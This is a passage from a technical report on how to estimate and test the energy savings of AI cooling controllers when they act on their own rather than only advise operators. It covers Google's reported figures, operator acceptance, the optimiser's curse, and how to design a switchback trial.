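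The 10-point difference also can't be attributed to the move from advising to acting alone. The 2016 figure comes from a test in which people followed the advice closely, and it may be a best case. The 2018 figure is an average over several sites and many months, which would probably be lower than the best test result even if neither the limits nor the mode had changed. Savings also vary by site. Luo and colleagues measured savings about 4 points apart at their two sites, so moving from one site to several could shift the result by some points in either direction.

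The change of measure matters less. Cooling energy is the number of tons of cooling multiplied by the energy used per ton, so a plant can save energy by lowering its kW/ton or by needing less cooling. A plant that cut its kW/ton by 30% and also needed 14% less cooling would use 0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60 of its original energy, a saving of about 40%. The change of measure could therefore in principle explain the whole gap between Google's figures, but a 14% drop is unlikely because most of the heat comes from the computers, and the plant has to remove it whoever is in control.

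The baseline is a bigger problem. Operators told Gamble and Gao that the recommendation system had taught them better practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. If they kept up those practices when the AI was off, and Google's historical baseline included that period, then the baseline already included some of the benefit of the advice. For example, if the new habits had cut a plant's cooling energy from 100 units to 86, a further 30% saving would bring it down to about 60 units, which matches the 40% saving in the 2016 test.

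The 2016 baseline also involved machine learning. Google's 2014 post *Better data centers through machine learning* reported that Gao's models predicted PUE with 99.6% accuracy. When staff had to take some servers offline for a few days, they used the models to adjust the cooling and limit the loss of efficiency. If such adjustments had become routine by 2016, the 40% saving was in addition to the savings from them.

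The AI also changed. In 2016 the networks that chose the actions predicted PUE, while the 2018 system predicted energy consumption. Any savings lost because the 2018 system rejected low-confidence actions count as part of the loss from safety constraints, but the effects of improvements to the model do not. If the 2018 model was better, the drop from 40 to 30 percent understates the loss from tighter limits.

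The true mode gap at Google was probably smaller than 10 points, and could even have been negative, because the test conditions inflated the 2016 figure and the trailing average and the baseline may have lowered the 2018 one. The constraint cost is harder to judge, since it could be larger than the mode gap if direct control itself added several points of savings. Gamble and Gao, who knew the system well, evidently believed that the narrower range reduced savings, but they published no comparison of the AI's performance under the two sets of limits. The manager has no good reason to multiply the plant's own 10% by three quarters.

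### What Google has disclosed since

Google does not appear to have published a newer figure for the savings from AI-controlled cooling in its data centres. In the highlights of its 2026 environmental report, Google (2026) reported avoiding more than 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025 through measures including more efficient hardware and software and clean energy purchases, but gave no separate figure for cooling. The system may well still be running, since Uptime Institute (2025) referred in the present tense to Google's AI adjusting chillers and pump speeds every five minutes.

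People connected with the project still use the old figures. In the 2024 interview, Gao gave the 40% figure for the pilot but no separate figure for direct control. DatacenterDynamics' *Jim Gao*, a short profile, credits him with reducing Google's cooling energy by "over 30%". *Built on operational expertise*, from his company Phaidra, claims "up to 40%" at a single facility. Both can be true because they probably describe different modes and sites.

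There is also some doubt about what kind of AI produced the savings. Many accounts, including Su and colleagues' 2024 review, ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* and Gao's own, call it reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, does not count Google's data centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning. It requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which software uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and picks the best.

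The survey's caution is reasonable, because neither of Google's posts on the 2016 and 2018 systems uses the term "reinforcement learning", and both describe networks that forecast the effects of possible actions, which would fit either method. The label doesn't change how much energy Google saved, but it does affect which other systems make a fair comparison and how much to expect a similar controller to improve after launch.

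The survey's author, Pranjal Rawat, also found that well-documented deployments of reinforcement learning typically improve on established systems by only one or two percent. Most of those deployments are in online services such as advertising and video recommendation, so they are only a rough guide to cooling plants, where Luo and colleagues measured much larger gains. Still, savings of 30 to 40% would be exceptional, and Google has released much less detail about its measurements than Luo and colleagues did about their trials.

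## Correcting advisory results for what operators did

The example plant's 10% saving also needs correcting, because it reflects the operators' choices as well as the AI's. Operators reject some bad advice, which makes the saving higher than the AI would achieve alone. They also skip good advice when they are busy, act late, or make only part of a change, all of which usually lower the saving. Over time they learn from the advice, so the plant may run better even when the AI is off. The advisory saving can therefore overestimate or underestimate the saving in autonomous mode, even if the safety limits stay the same.

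### A plant that follows 60% of the advice

A second constructed plant would use 1 MWh every hour under its fixed rules. The AI makes one recommendation an hour. Over 100 hours the operators follow 60 recommendations, an acceptance rate of 60%, and the plant saves 25% in those hours. In the other 40 hours it runs on its fixed rules and saves nothing. It would have saved 5% in those 40 hours if the operators had followed the advice.

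| | Energy saved | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed hours only | 15 MWh | 60 MWh | 25% |
| All hours | 15 MWh | 100 MWh | 15% |
| All hours, if operators had followed all the advice | 17 MWh | 100 MWh | 17% |

An autonomous AI that sent the same recommendations to the equipment, within the same limits, would save 17%. The followed-hours figure is 8 percentage points too high, and the all-hours figure is 2 points too low.

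Let *a* be the acceptance rate, *f* the saving in followed hours, and *r* the saving that the refused advice would have produced. The all-hours saving is *af*, and full execution would save *af* + (1 − *a*)*r*. The all-hours figure is therefore too low by (1 − *a*)*r*, and the followed-hours figure is too high by (1 − *a*)(*f* − *r*).

The all-hours figure is too low if the refused advice would have saved energy, and too high if it would have wasted energy. If the refused advice would have raised energy use by 10%, full execution would save 15 − 4 = 11%, and the operators' refusals would have added 4 points to the saving.

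An average can hide both kinds of refusal. Suppose that in 24 of the 40 hours nobody had time to act, and the advice would have saved 15%. In the other 16, the operators thought the advice was wrong, and following it would have raised energy use by 10%. The average is still a 5% saving. An AI that acted in the 24 hours and left the plant on its rules in the 16 would save 15 + 3.6 = 18.6%. A safety limit that matched the operators' objections exactly would therefore have a constraint cost of −1.6 points. Real limits won't match the objections exactly, but the engineers can try to match them only if someone has written them down.

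### Counting every hour or only the followed ones

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients in a trial don't take their treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they complied. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who complied. Patients who take every pill may have been healthier to begin with, so a per-protocol analysis can overstate the treatment's benefit.

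At the plant, the 15% is the intention-to-treat estimate and the 25% is the per-protocol estimate. Selective compliance can distort the per-protocol estimate in two ways. First, operators may follow advice mostly in hours when the plant would have used less energy anyway. If they follow worthless advice only on mild days, when the plant uses 8% less energy than average, the advice will seem to save 8%. Adjusting the baseline for weather and load removes most of this error. Second, operators may follow advice mostly in the hours when it saves the most, and no baseline can correct for that. In the constructed plant, the 25% is exactly right for the hours when operators followed the advice, but it is a bad forecast for the other hours.

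Intention-to-treat analysis avoids both errors because the operators' choices don't affect which hours are counted. However, it measures the effect of offering advice to these particular operators, not of letting the AI act.

The acceptance rate alone says little about whether advice improves outcomes. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of software that advises intensive-care staff on ventilator settings. The trial randomised patients to advice or usual care and compared the groups regardless of how much advice staff followed. Staff followed 88% of the advice within two hours, but the median time on a ventilator was 10.1 days with advice and 9.5 days without. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial included only 112 of a planned 274 patients, partly because of the COVID-19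 pandemic, so it could have missed a real benefit. Patients in the advice group had fewer episodes of low blood oxygen (44 against 101).

The 88% may also be higher than it would be in everyday use, since staff had extensive training and a round-the-clock hotline. Some of the "followed" advice probably matched what staff would have done anyway. A plant can check for this by running the AI in shadow mode before the advisory trial and counting how often the operators' own settings match its recommendations.

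Some managers may want to correct the all-hours figure by dividing it by the acceptance rate. This resembles a standard method for trials in which researchers can encourage a treatment but not enforce it. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) describes one such trial, which randomly encouraged households to switch on a thermostat feature that responds to electricity prices. Researchers can divide the difference in outcomes between the encouraged homes and the others by the difference in the share that switched the feature on. This gives the effect on homes that switched it on because of the encouragement, but not the effect on homes that would never use it.

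Dividing has the same limitation at the plant. It gives 15% ÷ 0.6 = 25%, the same figure as for the followed hours. To forecast autonomous mode from it, the manager would have to assume that the refused advice was as good as the accepted advice.

### Why predicted savings run high

The missing number is *r*, which the AI's model can forecast. The forecast will usually be too high because the AI tends to pick actions that its model overrates (the optimiser's curse).

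Suppose three settings would each save 10%. The model's forecast for each one is equally likely to be 3 percentage points too high or 3 too low, independently of the others, so each forecast is right on average. The AI picks the setting with the highest forecast. That forecast is 7% if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, and 13% otherwise. The average forecast for the chosen setting is therefore (7 × 13 + 7) ÷ 8 = 12.25%, while the real saving is 10%. With ten settings to choose from, the average forecast would be almost exactly 13%.

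James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect in 2006, used a similar example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, because that option will usually have the highest estimate despite the errors. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler replaced some miscalculated figures from the original paper but confirmed this pattern.

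Cooling plants are prone to this overestimate. Luo and colleagues' system chose among up to 100,000 candidate actions, many of which probably had similar true energy use. If the prediction errors were independent, the best-looking of 100,000 equally good candidates would appear more than four standard deviations better than it was. The real effect is smaller because the errors are far from independent. A model that is wrong about one setting is usually wrong in the same direction about similar settings.

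Ordinary checks on the model don't solve the problem. Bastani and colleagues examined four common defences of such forecasts: that the model is accurate on new data, that past actions were random, that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, and that one model chose the actions while another evaluated them. They constructed cases in which all four held and the forecast gain was still far too large. The cause was regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting noise but also biases its estimates where data are scarce. An optimiser can exploit that bias even when it is too small to notice in past data.

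One alternative is to skip the model and look only at past occasions when the plant happened to use the setting the AI would have chosen, giving more weight to the rarer matches. This needs some randomness in the past actions, so it can't work at a plant whose rules have always produced the same setting.

A system may still bring a benefit even if its forecast was inflated. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind two refugee-placement schemes before publishing it. One team responded with estimates that don't rely on a model, and these established gains.

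The forecast is likely to be worst for refused advice, because operators tend to refuse advice that looks strange, and the model has the least data on strange settings. Suppose operators followed the advice in 60% of hours. In those hours the model predicted a saving of 30% and the plant saved 25%. In the refused hours the model predicted 20%, but the plant would have saved only 5%. Using the raw forecast for the refused hours gives an estimated saving of 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20 = 23% for full execution. Scaling that forecast down by the error in the followed hours (25 ÷ 30) gives 21.7%. Both estimates are well above the true 17%.

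### Predicted against verified savings

The best field evidence would come from plants with both a forecast saving and a verified saving for the same AI controller. Such pairs seem rare. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on advanced heating and cooling control described tests in real buildings. Homes in the Illinois home-efficiency programme achieved about half of the projected saving, which remains a useful warning, but the programme concerned insulation and furnaces, not controllers.

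Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on field tests and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable results. They recommend testing for at least a week, and ideally a month, against a measured baseline in the same building. Giving longer tests more weight, they found average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings among the tests they considered reliable. Some papers reported energy savings of around 50%. The 16% and 13% averages are a better starting point for a forecast than a single prominent result, though they cover many kinds of controller and building.

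Even a metered saving can be wrong if the meter covers only part of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated a building during five cold days, with an advanced controller running one quarter of the floor area. The controller let that quarter get cooler, and its heating cost fell by $1.83, or 18%. But heat flowed in from the rest of the building, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saved $0.62, about 1.5% of its bill.

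In a simple two-zone building with steady energy prices, the error depends on how easily heat moves through the walls. Khabbazi and Kircher showed that the ratio of false to true savings equals the heat flow per degree between the two zones divided by the heat flow per degree between the controlled zone and the outdoors. In their building that ratio is 90 ÷ 45 = 2, so about two-thirds of the apparent saving was false. For a room with no outside walls, the entire apparent saving would be false. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the 2025 review, 46 tested only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this error.

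Partial acceptance causes the same problem in a cooling plant. If the AI advises slower pumps together with a new chiller setpoint, and the operator changes only the pumps, the chillers may have to work harder. A meter on the pumps would then show a saving that doesn't appear in the plant's total bill. Advice can also affect energy use in later hours. For example, cooling a building early moves some energy use from the next hour into the hour when the operator follows the advice. Hour-by-hour accounting, like that used for the constructed plant, therefore works only if the effects don't carry over much.

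### The same controller in both modes

Cars approaching traffic lights provide some of the cleanest comparisons between advising and acting. A traffic light can broadcast when it will change, and software can calculate the speed that will get a car through with the least fuel. The car can tell the driver that speed or adopt it automatically.

Rakha, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Field Testing of Eco-Speed Control Using V2I Communication*, had 32 drivers make 2,048 trips through a junction on a test track in Virginia. Each driver drove with no information, with a countdown until the lights changed, with a spoken target speed, and with software controlling the accelerator and brakes. Compared with no information, the countdown reduced fuel use by 18.3%, the spoken advice by 27.7% and automatic control by 37.8%. These figures are averages of the percentage savings in eight conditions. Comparing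 total fuel use instead gives savings of about 26% with spoken advice and 36% with automatic control.

*GlidePath* (Wu, Barth and Boriboonsomsin, 2017) reports a similar test with 216 runs, in which the advice appeared as a band of speeds on the dashboard.

| | Rakha and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with advice | 26% | 5% |
| Saving with automatic control | 36% | 21% |
| Fuel used by automatic control, compared with advice | 14% less | 17% less |

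The percentages in the table come from total or average fuel use in each mode. The *GlidePath Factsheet*, an earlier summary of the second project by the US Department of Transportation's ITS JPO, gave savings of 7% and 22%.

The mode gap was negative in both tests, with the advisory saving smaller than the autonomous one by about 10 points in the first and 16 in the second. Neither team tightened the safety limits for automatic control, so these differences are execution effects. The first test is stronger evidence because the same drivers used every mode. In the second, Wu and colleagues had only four drivers for the manual runs, used a different, trained driver for the automatic ones, and made only one automatic run in each condition. They also used a model to estimate fuel use from the car's recorded speeds.

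The drivers were there to follow the advice but couldn't follow it well, so refusal can't explain much of the difference. In the Virginia test, the automatic system adjusted the speed every tenth of a second, while the spoken advice came every two seconds to allow for human reaction time and communication delays. Most drivers found the target speed very hard to follow, and 84% thought spoken advice was the worst option for saving fuel, although on average it saved more than the countdown. So operators' opinions of advice are weak evidence of how much it saves.

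Following advice late can be worse than not having it. In one condition of the *GlidePath* test, the car approached the light at 20 miles an hour, seven seconds after it turned green. The typical driver without advice just got through on yellow and used 61 grams of fuel per mile. The software advised speeding up slightly, and under automatic control the car got through using 56 grams per mile. The typical driver with advice didn't speed up soon enough, had to stop at the red light, and used 111 grams per mile.

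Advice to speed up was best for a car that would do so at once, but poor for a slow driver. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) develops this idea into a mathematical framework for recommendations that account for people following them only some of the time. An advisory AI tuned this way would make unnecessarily cautious choices if the vendor switched it to autonomous mode without retuning it. If the vendor does retune it, part of the change in savings will come from the new tuning.

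Outside transport the comparisons are less direct. In *Welfare Effects of Home Automation Technology with Dynamic Pricing*, Bollinger and Hartmann analysed an experiment in which an electric utility randomly assigned technology to homes. Automation reduced demand more than twice as much as a device that only told people about price changes. Because that device didn't recommend settings, some of the difference may come from people not knowing what to do. In burn care, *Pediatric burn resuscitation*, a review, reports that urine output in an experiment on burned sheep fell below target less often under an automatic system than under technicians. It also reports that most physicians were uncomfortable with full automation, so developers built a system that makes hourly recommendations instead.

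The 10 or 16 points from the cars are not a suitable correction for a cooling plant. A driver who reacts two seconds late may miss the light, but a cooling plant barely changes in that time. Plants are more likely to lose savings because operators don't act on the advice, or act on it much later. If an operator applies hourly advice 15 minutes late and the saving builds up evenly, an hour that shows a 15% saving would have shown 20% with immediate action.

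### When operators keep what they have learned

Operators who learn from the AI, as Google's did, also run the plant more efficiently when they aren't using it. Suppose the operators at the 60% plant pick up habits that cut energy use by 3% whenever they aren't following the advice. Over 100 hours the plant then uses 60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.97 = 83.8 MWh.

The advisory saving is 16.2% when measured against the plant's old energy use of 100 MWh. If the engineers switch the AI off for a while to get a fresh baseline, they will record 97 MWh, and the advisory saving will be 13.6%. Full execution would use 83 MWh, a saving of 17% against the old baseline and 14.4% against the new one. A manager who compared the advisory saving against the old baseline (16.2%) with the autonomous saving against the new one (14.4%) would think that autonomy had made things worse, when it had reduced energy use by a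 further 0.8 MWh.

The old baseline is the right one for deciding whether the whole AI project was worthwhile, because the habits came from the project. The new baseline shows what the AI adds now. Either baseline works for comparing the two modes, as long as it is the same for both. Operators may lose the habits once they no longer run the plant, which would matter whenever they took back control.

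### What to log

Five records are needed for each recommendation: the advice, the operator's decision, the reason, the delay and the action taken. An invented log might look like this:

| Advice | Decision | Reason | Delay | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise chilled water to 46°F | Accepted | None needed | 4 minutes | 46°F |
| Raise chilled water to 48°F | Partly accepted | Humid day | 10 minutes | 47°F |
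| Turn off pump 2 | Refused | Pump 1 unreliable | None | No change |
| Add a cooling tower | No response | Shift handover | None | No change |

The control system should automatically record the action and the delay, because an operator may click "accept" and then get called away. The last two rows had the same effect on the plant, but they need separate labels because an autonomous AI wouldn't miss advice during a handover, whereas the unreliable pump is a reason for a new safety limit. Vizcaychipi and colleagues separated advice that staff followed, advice they didn't act on, and advice after which they changed at least one setting in the opposite direction. The last group was only 3% of the total, but those cases deserve a closer look because the staff evidently disagreed with the advice.

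Storing the model's forecast for each recommendation, along with the energy used afterwards, also lets engineers measure how much too high the forecasts are in hours when operators followed the advice. Engineers should keep recording the plant's settings when the AI is off, since a gradual drift towards the AI's usual choices would suggest that operators are learning from it.

With such a log, the manager at the first plant can begin to correct the 10%. Suppose that figure covers all hours, the operators followed the advice in 60% of them, and energy use was equal in every hour. If the engineers know only that the unused advice could have raised energy use by as much as 5% or cut it by as much as 15%, full execution would save between 8% and 16%.

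Now suppose the log shows that nobody responded in 30% of hours and that operators refused the advice as unsafe or wasteful in the other 10%. The engineers might judge that the unanswered advice would have saved 5 to 15%, and that the refused advice would have increased energy use by 0 to 10%. The range for full execution then narrows to between 10.5% and 14.5%. This forecast still assumes an AI that acts once an hour within the operators' wide limits. Acting every five minutes may raise it, and narrower limits may lower it. Because both ranges for the unused advice are judgements, the manager would need to try some of that advice to narrow the forecast further.

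## Running a fair comparison on a live system

To try the unused advice, the manager has to experiment on a plant that people depend on. The manager could run the plant in advisory mode on some days and autonomous mode on others, then compare energy use. But the difference may be only two or three percentage points, and a hot week or a faulty sensor can easily change energy use by more than that.

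### The trials at two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared their autonomous AI with fixed rules. At each of their two sites, a university and a commercial building, they alternated the AI and the rules daily for three months, so both controllers ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, a controller that ran on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday one week ran on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday the next, which also kept the loads similar.

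Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each changeover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where the plant spent more time. The AI used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

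These savings are relative to rules that engineers had already tuned, and they are averages over very different conditions. The AI saved more in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the AI has fewer options when equipment is running near full capacity.

The cumulative saving rose during the trials, and the paper gives three possible reasons: the AI had more data to learn from, engineers fixed its software, and autumn weather left more room for savings. We can't tell from the trials how much each one contributed. Engineers also changed the software that turns the AI's choices into equipment commands several times, so the 9% and 13% savings each came from more than one version of the system.

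Luo and colleagues did not test individual components. Testing one would have meant running two versions of the AI side by side for long enough to meet a range of conditions, and three months was too short. The trials therefore don't show how much the safety limits reduced performance. They also don't show how the AI would have performed as an adviser, because it was always either in control or off.

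### Fixing the metric and the baseline

The manager should write down the main measure before the trial starts, to avoid picking the most flattering one afterwards. For a cooling plant, a sensible choice is the total electricity used by the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, alongside a measure of harm such as how many minutes the supply water is above its temperature limit.

Luo and colleagues also measured the energy use of the whole chiller plant, but that total excludes the building's fans, which may have to work harder if the AI supplies warmer water. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), a widely used set of rules for measuring energy savings, calls such changes outside the measured equipment "interactive effects". Under a draft of *IPMVP Core Concepts* from EVO, which publishes the protocol, analysts should estimate the size of these effects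 and may ignore them only if they are small. Where an AI controls only part of a building, Khabbazi and Kircher propose using room temperatures to correct for heat flowing in from the other rooms, without estimating baseline energy use.

The baseline should be measured on the same plant, running under rules that stay fixed during the trial. A simulated baseline is riskier. According to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), studies that controlled whole buildings but compared them with simulations reported average savings of 26%, which may be a systematic overestimate.

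An error in the baseline matters much less for the mode gap than for the savings themselves. If *B* is the baseline energy, *E*ₚ the energy used in advisory mode and *E*ₐ the energy used in autonomous mode, then

mode gap = (*B* − *E*ₚ) ÷ *B* − (*B* − *E*ₐ) ÷ *B* = (*E*ₐ − *E*ₚ) ÷ *B*.

In the first constructed plant, the baseline was 1,000 MWh a month, advisory mode used 800 and autonomous mode used 820, so the savings were 20% and 18%, a gap of 2 percentage points. If the true baseline were 950 MWh, the advisory saving would fall to 15.8%, but the gap would only change to 2.1 points. A trial meant to compare the two modes can therefore spend most of its days on them and only a few on the fixed rules.

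### Adding the advisory mode

Luo and colleagues' system would need little new equipment to run in advisory mode. On advisory days, the switch that lets the AI control the plant could stay off, and operators could view the AI's choices on a screen and enter the ones they accept.

A trial with four modes would fill in most of what the manager wants to know:

| Mode | Who sets the plant | Limits |
|---|---|---|
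| Fixed rules | The rule-based controller | Its own |
| Wide advisory | Operators, using the AI's advice | Those operators work within now |
| Narrow advisory | Operators, using the AI's advice | Those proposed for the autonomous AI |
| Narrow autonomous | The AI | Those proposed for the autonomous AI |

Comparing the three AI modes gives the mode gap, the constraint cost when people are in charge, and the execution effect within narrow limits. The comparison leaves out a fourth mode, in which the AI acts within wide limits, because the safety engineers may not allow it.

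Everything else about the AI should be the same in all three AI modes, which takes some care with a system that learns. Luo and colleagues retrained their AI every day. In a trial of the autonomous and advisory modes, the autonomous days would probably teach such an AI more than the advisory days, and its advice would improve as a result. This doesn't harm the comparison if both modes use the same version on any given date. The simplest way to ensure that is to freeze the model. If the engineers have to update it, they should update every mode together and record the date.

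*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the changes made during its trial, so readers can tell which results came before each one. The physical experiment officially began on 13 February. The researchers updated the AI on 7 March, because heat lamps had been giving off too little heat to represent a real building's occupants and equipment, and updated it again on 13 March. The AI and the rule-based controller had to keep the room within the same temperature range, which is the right way to compare controllers when the trial is not testing the limits themselves.

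The advisory days should resemble normal work. If the control room usually has time to review one recommendation an hour, the trial should offer one an hour, with the usual staff. The manager has to decide in advance what the plant does when nobody responds to a recommendation, such as staying on its fixed rules. Every hour counts towards the mode scheduled for that day, even if operators refuse the advice or the autonomous AI falls back to the rules.

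### Assigning days to modes

There are four common ways to divide the time or the sites between modes:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Run one mode for a season or a year, then the other | The result includes the effect of anything else that changed |
| On-off | Switch between modes a few times, for days or weeks at a stretch | A few stretches may differ by chance, and engineers may choose convenient times |
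| Randomised alternating | Draw the mode for each day or week by lot | Effects can carry over from one mode to the next |
| Parallel sites | Run different modes at different sites at the same time | Sites differ, so the trial needs many of them |

A before-and-after study usually corrects for weather with a simple model. Suppose that before a plant installed the AI, it used 5,000 kWh a day plus 250 kWh for each degree that the average temperature exceeded 15°C. The model predicts 7,500 kWh on a 25°C day, so if the plant uses 6,750 kWh with the AI, it has saved 750 kWh, or 10%. The model can't correct for things it leaves out, such as a new tenant or a cleaned heat exchanger. If a manager runs advisory mode one summer and autonomous mode the next, the model also can't correct for a year of improvements to the AI.

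Even so, this may be the only choice for a change that is hard to reverse. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, by Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues, studied a recommended set of building control rules at several sites. Using several sites makes it less likely that one odd building drives the result, but it doesn't fix a weak baseline at any of them.

If engineers can switch software on and off, they can do so at random, which is a better design than comparing before and after installation. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random switching on two years of hourly data from 639 commercial buildings. The researchers added an artificial change in chilled water temperature to the data, so they knew the true saving. Random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74% over the before-and-after method, and typically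 took 36 weeks instead of 104. It did much better when a building's occupancy changed partway through. Because the change in water temperature was artificial, the study is better evidence about the statistical method than about how a real plant reacts to frequent switching.

The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a field test of the method in a Chicago building, which switched at random between its normal control and a software company's strategy.

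Luo and colleagues alternated controllers on a fixed schedule, which falls between an on-off test and a randomised one. This balances the weather well, but staff always know which controller will run tomorrow and might put off maintenance until the AI is off. Delaying maintenance this way is harder if the schedule is random and the manager reveals each day's controller only that morning.

Assigning modes to days purely at random could give one mode too many Mondays. With four modes, a 28-day schedule avoids this, because each weekday occurs four times and each mode can run on one of them. The manager randomly assigns the four modes to the four Mondays, does the same for every other weekday, and makes a new draw every 28 days.

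Parallel designs suit products with many users. Clapp, List and colleagues (2022) gave smart thermostats to a random subset of homes, then followed all the homes for 18 months. They found little evidence of a significant effect on energy use, although engineering estimates had been optimistic. Few companies have enough cooling plants to do the same. If the true saving varies between plants with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 3-point difference between modes would take about 28 plants in each mode, however long the trial lasted.

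Splitting a single plant doesn't work either, because its chillers share the same water and affect each other. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes a similar problem in testing ride-hailing prices, where drivers who get the new prices change the market for those who don't. The company therefore switches the whole city back and forth between the old and new prices.

### Allowing for carry-over

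Switching has its own problem, because a plant's condition carries over from one day to the next. Suppose the fixed rules use 10,000 kWh a day and the AI uses 9,000 when it runs every day, a true saving of 10%. Suppose also that the AI leaves the water and the building slightly warm at the end of the day, which adds 200 kWh of cooling the next morning. When the AI runs every day, its 9,000 kWh includes this extra cooling. If the controllers alternate daily, the extra cooling is counted in the rules' energy use instead.

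The AI's days would then use 8,800 kWh and the rules' days 10,200, for an apparent saving of 13.7%. Dropping the first two hours only partly solves this. Even if the rules do all the extra cooling in those two hours, the AI still starts its days with a building the rules have left cool, and the apparent saving would be about 12%.

Longer periods reduce the error. If the controllers changed over weekly, the AI would use 62,800 kWh in its week and the rules 70,200 kWh, an apparent saving of 10.5%. But there would be fewer changeovers, so an unusually hot week could distort the result more.

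Luo and colleagues' AI planned only 15 minutes ahead, so it had no reason to leave work for the next day, though it could have done so by accident. A random schedule allows a direct check, because the AI will sometimes run for two days in a row. If it uses noticeably more energy on the second day than on the first in similar weather, two hours isn't long enough.

Operators' habits also carry over and last for months. Locking the fixed rules keeps new habits from affecting the baseline days. In the advisory modes, the random schedule spreads any improvement in operators' skills evenly between wide and narrow limits.

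### Adjusting for weather and load

Random assignment balances conditions only on average, so the analyst still has to adjust for the weather and load that each mode happened to get. The bands that Luo and colleagues used are easy to check, but the final average needs care. Here is an invented plant with two bands:

| | Mild hours | Hot hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trial | 60% | 40% |
| Energy under fixed rules | 200 kWh an hour | 400 kWh an hour |
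| Energy under the AI | 170 kWh an hour | 380 kWh an hour |
| Saving | 15% | 5% |

Averaging the two percentages by time gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%, which overstates the saving on the bill because the plant uses more energy in hot hours, when the AI saves less. The plant uses an average of 280 kWh per hour under the rules and 254 under the AI, so the bill falls by 9.3%. Luo and colleagues weighted their bands by time but didn't say whether they averaged percentages or energy. Their AI also did best at low load, so averaging percentages would have made their savings look larger than the reduction in the bill.

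The weights also determine which season the result describes. If 60% of the hours in a normal year were hot, the same AI would save 24 of 320 kWh in an average hour, or 7.5%. One set of results from Luo and colleagues covers 19 July to 1 November 2021. They thought the range of weather in their trials gave some confidence that the AI would work all year. Even so, a forecast for the year should weight each band by how often it occurs and mark the savings as unknown in any band the trial never reached.

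Adjusting for load can hide part of an effect, because the controller may affect the load. An AI can lower the load by under-cooling the building, and comparing it with the rules at equal load rightly gives it no credit for that. But the comparison also gives it no credit for reducing waste so that the building needs less cooling. Reporting the result with and without the load adjustment would show whether this matters.

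### How many days the trial needs

Suppose that after these adjustments, a plant's daily energy use still varies with a standard deviation of 8% of the baseline, and that each day is independent of the others. The manager wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The number of days needed in each mode is

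*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ *d*)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of 3 points, *n* is about 112. A three-month trial like those of Luo and colleagues has about 45 days in each mode, which is enough to detect a difference of about 4.7 points.

Small differences are expensive because halving *d* quadruples the number of days. These are the requirements for the first constructed plant:

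| Comparison | True difference | Days in each mode |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI against fixed rules | 18 points | 4 |
| Wide against narrow limits, with people in charge | 5 points | 41 |
| People against the AI, within narrow limits | 3 points | 112 |
| Mode gap | 2 points | 252 |

A manager could show within two weeks that the AI beats the rules, but then need almost a year and a half to measure the gap between modes. The easiest way to shorten the measurement is to adjust the results with a good model of weather and load. If that cut the standard deviation from 8 points to 4, the 252 days would fall to 63.

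A comparison may need more days if unexplained energy use is correlated from day to day. Hot spells and busy periods last for several days, so a day that uses more energy than expected often follows another. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) gives a common approximation. If ρ is the correlation between one day's unexplained energy use and the next day's, *n* consecutive days carry as much information as *n* × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ) independent days. When ρ = 0.5, this is *n* ÷ 3. A before-and-after study would then need 336 days in each mode to match 112 independent days, and a trial that chose a mode at random each week would need about 39 weeks in each.

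Daily switching can make the same correlation useful. If the manager pairs neighbouring days and randomly assigns one day to each mode, a hot spell raises energy use on both days, so its effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. With ρ = 0.5, the requirement falls to about 56 days in each mode if carry-over is small. The best switching period is therefore the shortest one that the plant's carry-over allows.

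Hourly readings don't get around these numbers. A mode that runs for 45 days has 1,080 hourly readings, but they come from only 45 days assigned by lot, and an analyst who treats every hour as independent will report far too narrow an uncertainty range.

### Stating the uncertainty

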